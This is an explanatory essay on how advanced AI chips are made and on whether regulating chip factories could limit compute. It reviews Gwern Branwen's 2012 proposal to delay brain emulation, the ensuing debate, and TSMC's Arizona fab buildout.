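# Regulating advanced chip factories to limit AI computing power, and the argument that only states can do it

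## How advanced chips are made and why AI depends on them

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised computer chips, and only a handful of factories can make the most advanced ones. Those factories depend on machines from a few suppliers. Governments that control the factories or the machines can therefore influence how much computing power exists for AI and who gets it. The essayist Gwern Branwen made an early version of this argument in 2012 about whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain. He argued that states could delay it by regulating chip factories, but that private groups could not. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and some researchers have proposed limits on chip production worldwide.

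Researchers call the computing power that trains and runs AI systems *compute*. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. The computation that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up most of the difference by buying more chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites an estimate that about 40 percent of the growth in training compute comes from using more chips, 27 percent from better chips and 33 percent from longer training runs. Limiting chip factories can affect the number and quality of chips, which account for two thirds of that growth, but not the length of training runs.

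Developers spend this way because the results have been fairly predictable. As compute, data and model size grow, a model's average error falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law, although the curve doesn't reliably predict when a particular skill will appear. In *What you need to know about AI chips*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI progress, puts chips and computing time at 54 to 62 percent of all spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists. Running a finished model for millions of users also takes a great deal of compute, often more in total than training it did.

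### From design to data centre

To design an AI chip, engineers at a company such as Nvidia decide what it should do, build an abstract model of its logic, and use software to turn that model into a physical layout of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS. The designers draw the layout to fit technical data supplied by the factory, so they are committed to that factory's process from the start. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD send their design files to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. For nearly all AI chips, that foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

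The factory, or fab, works on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that are usually 300 millimetres across for advanced chips. It uses a set of photomasks, each of which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, like a stencil. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film of material and another coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects the mask's pattern on to the coating with ultraviolet light. Developing the coating opens gaps in the shape of the pattern, an etching tool removes the film under the gaps, and a wash removes the remaining coating. Other machines clean the wafer, polish its surface flat and implant substances that change the silicon's electrical behaviour. The early layers form the transistors, and the later ones form the metal wiring between them.

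Making a microchip takes hundreds of steps and up to 100 layers, which must line up to within nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. The finest layers on the newest chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. Older deep ultraviolet machines print the coarser layers. In testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, Isaacs (2025) counted more than 50 types of specialised tool in chipmaking, though policy debates focus mostly on lithography. A fab that lacks any essential tool cannot finish a wafer.

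Turning a blank wafer into a packaged AI chip takes roughly four to six months. *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into…*, from the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, put the time in the fab at about three months for TSMC's 5-nanometre process and well above that for its 3-nanometre process, which has more steps. Final assembly and testing take another four to eight weeks, according to ECIA, an electronics trade association. The delay also affects when TSMC records revenue. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that 3-nanometre production would begin in the second half of 2022 but bring in revenue only in early 2023, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*.

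The finished wafer usually goes to a separate plant, where machines cut it into individual chips (dies), test them and package the working ones. Packaging is itself a demanding step for AI chips. A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data from slow memory, so the package also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips joined by vertical connections through the silicon. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. TSMC places the stacks beside the processor on a shared base and wires them together, a technique it calls chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS.

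Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps. In late 2025 that was probably HBM, according to Epoch AI, and a Micron executive described the gap between demand and supply as the worst in his 25 years in the industry. When memory is short, a rule that slightly cuts processor output does not immediately reduce the number of finished AI chips, but a rule that limits memory could.

The packaged chips are mounted on circuit boards and installed in servers in data centres, where fast networks join thousands of them into one system. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a shortage of electricity can leave delivered chips idle. Even so, the record for computing capacity at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

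### Nodes and yield

A *node* is a generation of chipmaking process, named with a number of nanometres. The number once measured a real feature on the chip and no longer does, though smaller numbers still mean more advanced processes. TSMC, for example, describes its "4nm" technology as an enhanced version of its 5-nanometre one. "Leading-edge" nodes are the newest one or two in volume production. TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges, targets record five-fab ramp* (2026).

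Finer nodes pack more transistors into the same area. Smaller transistors need less electric charge to switch and signals travel shorter distances, so each operation uses less energy. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, though better design accounts for some of that. Finer nodes also increased computation per dollar. For decades the cost of making a chip depended little on how many transistors it held, as Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* explains, so doubling the number roughly halved the cost of each. This is the economic side of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

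That second gain has weakened, because the cost per transistor began to level off around 2012, according to the Stanford review's figures. Newer AI chips still do far more computation per dollar. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Part of that improvement, however, came from better chip architecture, and part from doing the arithmetic with fewer digits, since halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed. Number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little room to shrink them further. A chipmaker confined to older nodes can therefore get some of these gains, but it needs more chips and more electricity for the same amount of compute.

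*Yield* is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Monthly output is the number of wafers, times the chips on each wafer, times the yield, so a fab with excellent machines and a poor yield produces little. The simplest textbook model assumes that defects fall at random over the wafer, so that

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D the number of defects per unit of area. With one defect per ten square centimetres, a small chip of one square centimetre comes out with a yield of 90 percent. For a chip of eight square centimetres, about the size of the largest AI processors, the yield is 45 percent. Splitting that processor into two halves of four square centimetres raises the figure to 67 percent, which is one reason why designers now combine several smaller "chiplets" in a package. Actual yields tend to be better than the formula suggests, because designers build in spare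 circuits and switch off the faulty ones.

SemiAnalysis estimated that a fab with ten EUV machines could process only about 15,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres. Each wafer has room for about 60 of the largest processors, so the fab would produce roughly 400,000 working processors a month at a yield of 45 percent, and about 180,000 at 20 percent. New processes start with low yields, which engineers raise by finding the causes of defects one at a time. TSMC says yields on its 2-nanometre process have risen faster than they did on its 3-nanometre process. A rival that buys the same machines does not get the experience TSMC's engineers have gained.

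### The stock of chips and the yearly flow

A rule on fabs can limit only chips that have not been made yet. Each year, fabs add to the stock of chips already in data centres. Epoch AI measures both the stock and the additions in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. In January 2026 it estimated the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

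Each year's shipments of computing capacity are large relative to the existing stock because shipments have grown so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity chip designers ship each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If shipments multiply by 2.5 every year, the latest year's shipments make up 60 percent of everything ever shipped, and the latest two years' make up 84 percent. The table uses the same arithmetic to show roughly what a rule on fabs could do. It sets today's stock at 1 and ignores chips that wear out.

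| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| Flow stays at the past year's total | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Flow stops | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A complete halt to chip production would stop the world's stock of compute from growing but leave what already exists. A freeze would stop annual output from growing, but the stock would still more than double in two years. Either effect would be delayed, because wafers already in the fab would continue to become chips for months, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that delivered chips may take additional time to come online in a data centre.

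Wear would not shrink the stock of chips quickly either, because AI hardware generally lasts several years. Epoch AI estimates that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years, but developers replace old chips in that role because newer ones do the work more cheaply. If new chips stopped coming, developers would have reason to use the old ones for longer.

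### Denying chips to one country, or limiting them everywhere

Governments can regulate advanced chips for two different purposes. An *export control* is a rule that requires a licence to send goods, software or services abroad. The United States uses such rules to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China. A *production control* would limit or monitor how many chips anyone makes, or how powerful those chips are.

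Export controls mainly change who has compute. When demand exceeds supply, as it has for AI chips, Nvidia can sell the processors barred from China to buyers elsewhere, so the world total hardly changes. Each country's share does change, although export rules are only one influence on it. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Controls on chipmaking tools work more slowly than controls on chips because they hold back fabs that the target country would otherwise build. They can also lower world output somewhat if nobody else builds that capacity. Neither kind of control is fully effective. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its median estimate of 660,000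 would be roughly a third of the country's total.

Only production controls target the total amount of compute. This matters for any argument about delaying a technology, because a country that gains extra chips through export controls may well develop it faster. Sastry and colleagues likewise list redistributing AI development among countries and changing the overall pace of AI progress as separate policies.

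### Four properties of compute

The same paper, by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutes, explains why a regulator might target compute rather than AI's other inputs. Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in big buildings that use a lot of power. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with very few companies at several steps. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and human talent high on none.

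Of the four properties, concentration concerns fabs most directly. The paper discusses the other three mostly in relation to finished chips and the data centres that house them, but it treats concentration as a key factor that strengthens all three. For example, counting chips as they leave a few fabs is simpler than finding them after thousands of buyers have installed them. Some of the reasoning also applies to the fabs themselves, since a leading-edge fab is too large to hide and a supplier can refuse to sell machines for it.

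A drawback of regulating fabs, however, is that they also make chips for uses other than AI. TSMC makes smartphone processors as well as AI chips, and a cap on wafers would restrict both. Sastry and colleagues want any regime to leave non-AI and small-scale computing alone. A narrower rule would have to be based on each chip's specifications. The foundry can learn these from the design files, but designers can adjust them to stay just under a threshold.

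The paper also links concentration to inelastic supply, meaning that output responds slowly even when buyers will pay more. Entry barriers are high. EUV machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A restriction on existing producers would therefore hold for some time before newcomers could fill the gap, though how long is uncertain. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the supply chain could change and that some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently. They also acknowledge that controls give excluded countries a reason to build their own supply chains.

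## The 2012 proposal to delay brain emulation by regulating fabs

Gwern Branwen published *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012) ten years before the United States began its present controls on chipmaking. His subject was whole brain emulation, which would begin with a detailed scan of the brain to be modelled, as Sandberg and Bostrom explain in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Branwen asked whether anyone could delay emulation by slowing the progress of computers. His argument runs in five steps:

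1. Emulating a human brain takes enormous computing power.
2. Computers will become powerful enough only if Moore's law continues.
3. Moore's law continues only if companies can mass-produce cheap processors in ever more advanced fabs.
4. Those fabs are expensive, few in number and exposed to the power of states, though not to that of private groups.
5. Global regulation of fabs could therefore delay brain emulation.

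Branwen focused mostly on the third and fourth steps. He argued that if all research stopped, engineers could still make existing production somewhat cheaper, but prices would soon level off. If research continued without fabs, the new knowledge would be of little use, because small hand-made batches of chips would cost more with each added complication. He compared the industry to a bow tie, with many chip designers on one side, countless products containing chips on the other, and a narrow knot of factories between them. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. A chart in the essay shows 20 manufacturers at the old 130-nanometre node and five at 22 or 20 nanometres.

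Branwen thought economies of scale were too strong for regulation to push production into smaller, scattered plants. A fab needs a huge investment before it produces anything, and labour made up less than 10 percent of costs in the newer US fabs of the early 2000s, so moving to a low-wage country saves little. Manufacturing also gets cheaper and better as a company's total output grows, a pattern called the experience curve, which researchers have documented in about sixty other areas. Small plants would lose these advantages and make more expensive chips, which is what a regulator trying to slow progress would want.

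Branwen argued that the decades-long run of Moore's law doesn't prove it can't be stopped, because nobody had seriously tried. Governments had subsidised chip research, and the main producing countries had enjoyed an unusually peaceful period. He cited Ming China, which gave up its great ocean voyages, and Tokugawa Japan, which suppressed firearms, as precedents for a deliberate reversal. These are weak precedents for a worldwide rule, because each government acted within its own territory and didn't need its rivals to do the same.

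### Emulation or AI written from scratch

Branwen distinguished two routes to machines with human-level intelligence: brain emulation and "de novo" AGI, his term for artificial general intelligence that people write from scratch. An emulation needs a great deal of hardware because it copies the brain's way of working, including its inefficiencies. De novo AGI might need as much, but programmers might also find algorithms that never evolved and need far less.

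More powerful hardware would therefore help emulation more than written AI, while better mathematics would help written AI more. Branwen inferred that slower hardware progress would make emulation less likely to come first, and slower software progress would make it more likely. Slowing both might delay the two technologies without changing their order.

Branwen reported that people often regarded brain emulations as untrustworthy and dangerous, even as a threat to human survival, which might be a reason to delay them. He did not claim that delay was desirable. He called the question contentious and said that he could not make the "very solid case" that such a policy would need. Regulation would probably keep the price of computing from falling below a certain level, which would hurt makers of cheap embedded processors and buyers in poor countries. It would also upset businesses that had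 planned on further progress. "Poverty kills, and any delay in economic growth also kills," he wrote. He assumed for the sake of argument that someone had made the case, and asked only whether the policy could work.

AI turned out to need advanced chips just as emulation would, which weakens the argument about order in one respect. Developers built the leading AI systems of the 2020s by training large neural networks on rapidly growing amounts of compute. Branwen's main argument treated hardware as chiefly a constraint on emulation. He partly allowed for the overlap in a footnote, where he expected real systems to blend the two routes and gave a vast neural network based on brain imaging as a possible example. A limit on fabs today would reach AI developers first, because they buy most of the advanced chips. Brain emulation is a tiny field by comparison. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*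 (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it.

### Berglas's moratorium

Berglas had already proposed controlling chips to stop AI itself, in a paper with versions dated from 2009 to 2012. Branwen found the passage after writing his essay and quoted it in a footnote. Berglas argued that once researchers came close to artificial intelligence, a small team of clever programmers anywhere could complete it, and nobody could prevent them from learning how. Making powerful new chips, however, required large investments, very pure silicon, extremely precise machinery and big teams with many specialties. He therefore wanted governments to ban the manufacture of faster processors so that AI developers would run short of computing power.

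He cited controls on nuclear fuel as a precedent. Making an atomic bomb is relatively easy for someone who already has enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, he wrote, but making the material is much harder, and governments control it with some success. He also argued that society would reject a safe, affordable car that ran on plutonium, however useful it was, because it would spread plutonium everywhere. The comparison shows why his own proposal would be difficult, since fast computers were already everywhere and their owners valued them.

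Berglas later stopped believing that anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI, according to a personal communication cited in a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, which Branwen quotes. The quoted sentence doesn't include his reasons, so his change of mind adds little evidence either way. His original proposal is still closer to today's debate than Branwen's, because it targeted AI directly and did not depend on emulation.

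### How much compute an emulation needs

The first premise rests on estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom made at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute after a workshop in 2007. They did not know how much biological detail a faithful emulation would need, so they estimated the computing power required at several levels of detail. At the electrophysiology level, for example, the model divides the brain's neurons into 10^15 short sections called compartments. A computer performs about a thousand operations on each compartment at each step, and simulates each second of brain activity in ten thousand steps, which comes to 10^22 operations a second. The table lists five of the levels, with the earliest years in which they expected a million dollars to buy enough processing power, first on the fast trend of supercomputers and then on the slower trend of ordinary computers.

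| What the model represents | Operations a second | Memory (terabytes) | Year, fast trend | Year, slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Individual neurons that fire in spikes | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemicals of the cell's metabolism as well | 10^25 | 1 million | 2044 | 2087 |
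| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 310 trillion | 2111 | 2201 |

Branwen quoted a range from 10^18 to 10^43 and used the dates from the fast trend. The upper end matters little in practice. AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects evidence on the future of AI, notes that the workshop's participants considered 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 the most plausible levels, which still differ by a factor of up to ten million.

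The largest machines have now passed the lowest of the three. Frontier, a US government supercomputer, exceeded 10^18 operations a second in 2022, and El Capitan, which later replaced it at the top of the world ranking, reached about 1.8 × 10^18. Clusters of AI chips can do more, though in less precise arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so in theory a thousand of them reach 10^18 and 100,000 reach 10^20. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, which is roughly 10^22 operations a second. If an emulation needs electrical detail within each neuron, all these chips could just about run one human brain at normal speed, assuming that they worked together perfectly, which they would not.

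Progress has also fallen between the two trends. At roughly $30,000 each, a thousand H100s cost about $30 million. Sandberg and Bostrom's method for adjusting their dates to larger budgets puts 10^18 operations a second for $30 million at about 2014 on the fast trend and 2033 on the slow one. Nvidia launched the H100 between those dates, in 2022. The dates Branwen quoted were therefore too early, and a million dollars still does not buy 10^18 operations a second at that precision.

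Memory is a tighter constraint than speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons takes about 10^14 operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single modern AI chip can manage the arithmetic, but Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the simulation would take four to seven of them. A human brain would need about 28,000 to hold the 8,000 terabytes in the table, although fewer than a thousand could do the arithmetic. A researcher with too little processing power can run the emulation slowly, but the memory has to hold the whole brain at any speed. The data must also move between thousands of chips, and Zanichelli and colleagues identify the capacity of those connections as the other main hardware bottleneck in simulating mammal brains. Fabs are still relevant to the argument because they make memory chips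 too.

### What holds emulation back now

Researchers have already run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion connections on a cluster of about 14,000 graphics processors, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. An earlier simulation on Japan's K computer modeled the human cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, with 68 billion neurons and ran 578 times slower than real time.

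Neither was an emulation. Lu and colleagues used MRI and other brain scans to estimate how many neurons each small block of tissue held and how likely the blocks were to be connected. They then filled in the wiring by probability, without a map of anyone's synapses, the connections between neurons. Their model also had only 47.8 trillion connections, less than half the lowest estimate for a real brain, 100 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would contain the memory or report that it had none.

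Emulating a brain requires a map of it at the level of single synapses, and researchers have mapped almost none of the human brain in that detail. The largest human sample mapped this way is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007 percent of the brain, removed during epilepsy surgery. Imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Software identified about 16,000 cells but made errors, and experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron. At that speed, checking all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 150 million people a year of full-time work. Newer AI methods have cut the main error rates at least tenfold, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but complete maps still exist only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly.

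A wiring map also leaves out much of what determines how a neuron behaves, including the molecules at each synapse. Researchers can fill some of these gaps by recording the activity of living neurons. The most complete simultaneous recordings that distinguish single cells cover about 80 percent of the brain of a larval zebrafish and half the nervous system of *C. elegans*. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future, but see no fundamental barrier to mapping a mammal's wiring. They propose learning the rules by which structure determines activity in small animals, then applying those rules to larger brains. They describe the lack of data as a more fundamental limit than hardware.

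This weakens the link between Branwen's first premise and his conclusion. An emulation cannot run until all its requirements are met. If the computers are ready decades before the brain map, slowing the computers by five years would not delay emulation. Emulation does need vast compute, as he wrote, but a shortage of compute is not the main thing delaying it now.

Compute could still matter in two ways. First, Google used thousands of its own AI chips to trace the neurons in the human sample, and better AI is the main hope for cheaper correction, so more expensive chips would slow the mapping. Second, compute could become the main limit later if faithful emulation turns out to need 10^22 operations a second or more. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, ran many random scenarios for funding, scanning, neuroscience and computers. He found a significant chance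 of emulation before 2064, if it is possible at all, but the limiting technology varied between scenarios. Emulation tended to need less detail in the scenarios where it came early, and computing power was more often a problem where it came late. A rule on fabs would therefore have the most effect in scenarios where emulation would come late anyway.

### The forecasts on fab costs

Branwen expected fabs to become so expensive that the industry would remain concentrated and might even stall on its own. He put the price of a fab at about $1.5 billion in 1998, $2 billion in 2004, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. The rise after 2004 roughly follows Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a leading-edge fab doubles about every four years. He thought it "not impossible" that a single leading-edge fab would cost more than $100 billion, after inflation, in the 2020s or 2030s.

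Fab costs have risen more slowly than a doubling every four years, which would take them from $5 billion in 2010 to $80 billion in 2026. *Slowing Moore's Law* was later updated with an estimate of $20 billion for a TSMC fab in 2017 and more than $32 billion for one planned for 2028. A rise from $5 billion to $32 billion in 18 years means costs double about every seven years, before adjusting for inflation. At that rate a fab would reach $100 billion around 2039, and later still in constant prices. The comparison is rough because the fabs differ in size. TSMC has announced spending of more than $100 billion in Arizona, but that pays for several fabs.

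Branwen also quoted people who expected rising costs to end Moore's law soon. One analyst said in 2012 that it would stop driving high-volume production in 2014, and in an economic model, the first signs of slower growth appeared somewhere between 2015 and 2025. Branwen suspected that companies would refuse to make such large investments because they would be bad business. But they kept investing, and TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. The essay also reproduced an industry estimate that the cost of each logic gate, a small group of transistors, would stop falling after the 28-nanometre node. This more limited forecast was more accurate, as the cost per transistor did begin to level off at about that time. Chipmakers continued anyway because customers would pay for faster and more efficient chips.

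Branwen's expectation of further concentration has held up well. He counted five manufacturers at 22 or 20 nanometres, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now compete to make the most advanced processors. The economies of scale he described have kept new entrants out even though demand for chips is very high. After the 2011 floods in Thailand damaged factories, he also predicted hard-disk prices for four specific dates. All four predictions were wrong because prices recovered more slowly than he expected. For August 2014 he predicted 79 gigabytes per dollar, and the actual figure was 33.

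### The forecast on China

In 2012 every leading-edge fab was in the United States or an allied country, but Branwen saw that this might change. China subsidised its chip industry heavily, and the architect of Loongson, a Chinese processor, projected that it would catch up with Intel and its peers by 2031. Branwen reasoned that if it did, the fabs that mattered for emulation in the 2040s might all be in China, where the United States could not easily impose a limit on them.

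It is too early to judge the projection because its date has not arrived. China has moved closer to the leaders but has not caught up. Its largest foundry, SMIC, makes 7-nanometre-class chips without EUV machines and is several generations behind TSMC's newest process. The projection did not allow for export controls, which have contributed to that gap and make the projection harder to judge.

Branwen also thought China was very unlikely to join an agreement to limit chips. He argued that the government's main task was economic growth, that large companies would defend their investments, and that officials saw international agreements as tools of a system stacked against them. He thought China felt entitled to develop as the West had done, and he speculated that people there might be less anxious about intelligent machines. He expected some of these attitudes to soften by 2040. The 2022 US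 restrictions did not test his forecast, because they did not require China's agreement. The United States used the industry's concentration against China while production elsewhere kept growing.

### The discussion on LessWrong

Branwen announced the essay on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed the risks of AI, and readers challenged it on several grounds. Some argued that markets would adapt. If one fab stopped, others would raise production and customers would cut back on less important uses. One reader pointed out that a temporary shortage does not prove that chips have become more expensive to make, and that investors will replace a lost factory as long as they expect a good return. A lasting effect would require reducing that expected return. This is a good objection to drawing conclusions from accidents, but a permanent regulation could reduce the return.

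Another reader thought that the industry could keep progressing on luxury sales alone, because wealthy customers would pay ten times as much for processors if they had no cheaper choice. Branwen replied that data centres already faced heavy energy and other costs, and that a tenfold rise in chip prices would be catastrophic. As evidence that buyers would not pay much more, he noted that the most expensive Intel processor he could find at an online shop cost $1,050. Later events support the reader's view, since AI companies now pay tens of thousands of dollars for a single chip and want more than the industry can make. Under a firm cap on output, high prices would change who got the chips but not how many were made, though they would make it more profitable to evade the cap.

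Readers also worried about the policy's effect on welfare. One wrote that better computers help researchers design drugs, detect diseases and save energy, and that humanity may need such advances to survive other dangers. Branwen agreed that slower chips would affect those dangers, but suggested that they could reduce them as well as increase them, because cheap computing might also help someone develop a biological weapon. He accepted that slower economic growth would have "horrific opportunity costs", and said that whether anyone should want the policy depended on difficult calculations he had not done.

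One reader objected that delaying hardware would be more likely to prevent both brain emulation and written AI than to let safe written AI come first, because nobody knew what obstacles written AI faced. Branwen answered that he had never claimed otherwise. Another reader thought the question hardly mattered, since engineers usually succeed without copying biology and emulation would arrive too late to compete. That prediction has held so far, as AI systems are in wide use while emulation researchers are still working on worms and flies.

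The most serious objection was political. Countries had struggled to agree on limits to carbon emissions, and they would be tempted to stay out of an agreement on chips for the same reason, since any country that refused to join would gain an advantage over those that did. Smugglers would supply chips to the rest. Branwen replied that stopping Moore's law would be easier than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, since a country that broke the agreement would have to keep advancing the leading technology without foreign suppliers. The reader answered that this showed only that enforcement was physically easier. The states with the most advanced chip industries would still have to restrain themselves, whereas the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons had let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. Branwen did not explain what would persuade the chip producers to agree.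 When someone else gave reasons why governments would not willingly hold back their own technology, he replied that he had already given most of them himself.

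## Building one leading-edge fab: TSMC in Arizona

Branwen's argument assumes that fabs are so expensive and slow to build that nobody can quickly add new ones. TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is a useful test because the company has been announcing and revising its plans there for more than six years. In May 2020, TSMC (2020) proposed a single fab that would process 20,000 wafers a month at 5 nanometres. Construction would start in 2021 and production in 2024, and spending through 2029 would total about $12 billion. That fab is now in volume production, workers are installing machines in a second, and planned spending has grown to $265 billion.

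### From announcement to volume production

Construction of the first fab began in April 2021, according to RTTNews' *TSMC Delays Start Of Chip Production In Arizona Plant*. The first chipmaking tools arrived about 20 months later, in December 2022, and President Biden went to Phoenix to mark the occasion. Volume production was still two years away.

A large fab holds about 2,000 tools, each with some 50 connections to power, water, gases and other services, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest. After technicians install the tools, engineers test each one, adjust the whole sequence and run trial wafers until enough chips work. Customers also test sample chips before they place large orders. TSMC's trouble in Phoenix began with installation. Mark Liu, then its chairman, told investors in July 2023 that the company was short of skilled workers, and he postponed the start of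 production from 2024 to 2025.

TSMC now gives the fourth quarter of 2024 as the start of volume production, which would just meet the original target. *Epilogue* (2026), a case study of the project, puts the start in early 2025, about a year behind schedule. Either way, volume production began at least three and a half years after construction started and about four and a half years after the announcement. The fab's yields are comparable to those of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*, so TSMC could evidently take its manufacturing experience to a new country.

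TSMC announced the second fab in December 2022 and planned to open it in 2026. In January 2024 Liu changed that to 2027 or 2028 and said that the choice of technology might depend on how much support the US government offered, according to TechPowerUp, a hardware news site. The building was finished by April 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps Up Overseas Expansion* (2025), but TSMC did not plan to move the tools in until 2026. In January 2026 TSMC brought production forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, The Tribune reported in *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. The current target is the third quarter of 2027.

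| Arizona fab | Process | First target for volume production | Actual or latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and its successor, A16 | End of the decade | 2028 at the earliest |
| Fourth and later | 2 nm and newer | None announced | No firm schedule |

TSMC broke ground on the third fab in April 2025, according to Blackridge Research's *TSMC Arizona Fab*. Chou (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, a Taiwanese report on TSMC's October results, says the fab will start production in 2028 at the earliest. In January 2026, TSMC was applying for permits for a fourth fab and a packaging plant. In December, President Trump attended a ground-breaking for what TSMC calls the site's fifth phase.

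Arizona has stayed about one generation behind Taiwan. The 5-nanometre process was TSMC's newest when the company announced the first Arizona fab, but by the time that fab opened, TSMC had been making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan for two years. The second fab will start making 3-nanometre chips nearly two years after Taiwan moved on to 2 nanometres. The gap is partly deliberate. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company reserves land in Taiwan for its newest process because early production has to work closely with research and development.

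### What the money pays for

The planned investment has risen more than twentyfold, mostly because TSMC keeps adding fabs.

| Date | Planned total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Two fabs |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |

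The average cost per fab rose from $12 billion in the first plan to $20 billion in the second, then levelled off. The latest total averages about $22 billion per fab or packaging plant. TSMC is also considering a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, Texas, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026).

TSMC has set no deadline for its $265 billion Arizona plan. When analysts asked for one in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the schedule depended on the market and customers' demand. TSMC expects to invest $60 billion to $64 billion worldwide in 2026. At that rate, the Arizona plan would take more than four years even if the company spent nothing elsewhere, and it is also building 13 plants in Taiwan. The full plan will therefore probably take until well into the 2030s unless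 TSMC's spending keeps rising quickly.

The building accounts for 20 to 40 percent of the capital cost of a new fab, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. For the Texas fab, that would be $4.5 billion to $9 billion, with most of the rest spent on tools. Finer processes need more expensive tools. TSMC's original plan for two fabs in Japan, at nodes between 40 and 6 nanometres, cost about $200,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, compared with $600,000 for the first Arizona plan.

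Over a fab's lifetime, its owner must also pay for materials, energy and staff. McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* models a fab in Taiwan that makes 400,000 wafers a year at 28 nanometres, a much older process. Tools account for about 35 percent of the average cost of a wafer, materials for 25 percent, construction and utilities for 10 to 15 percent each, and labour for less than 10 percent. Tools probably account for a larger share at the leading edge, because fabs there also need EUV machines.

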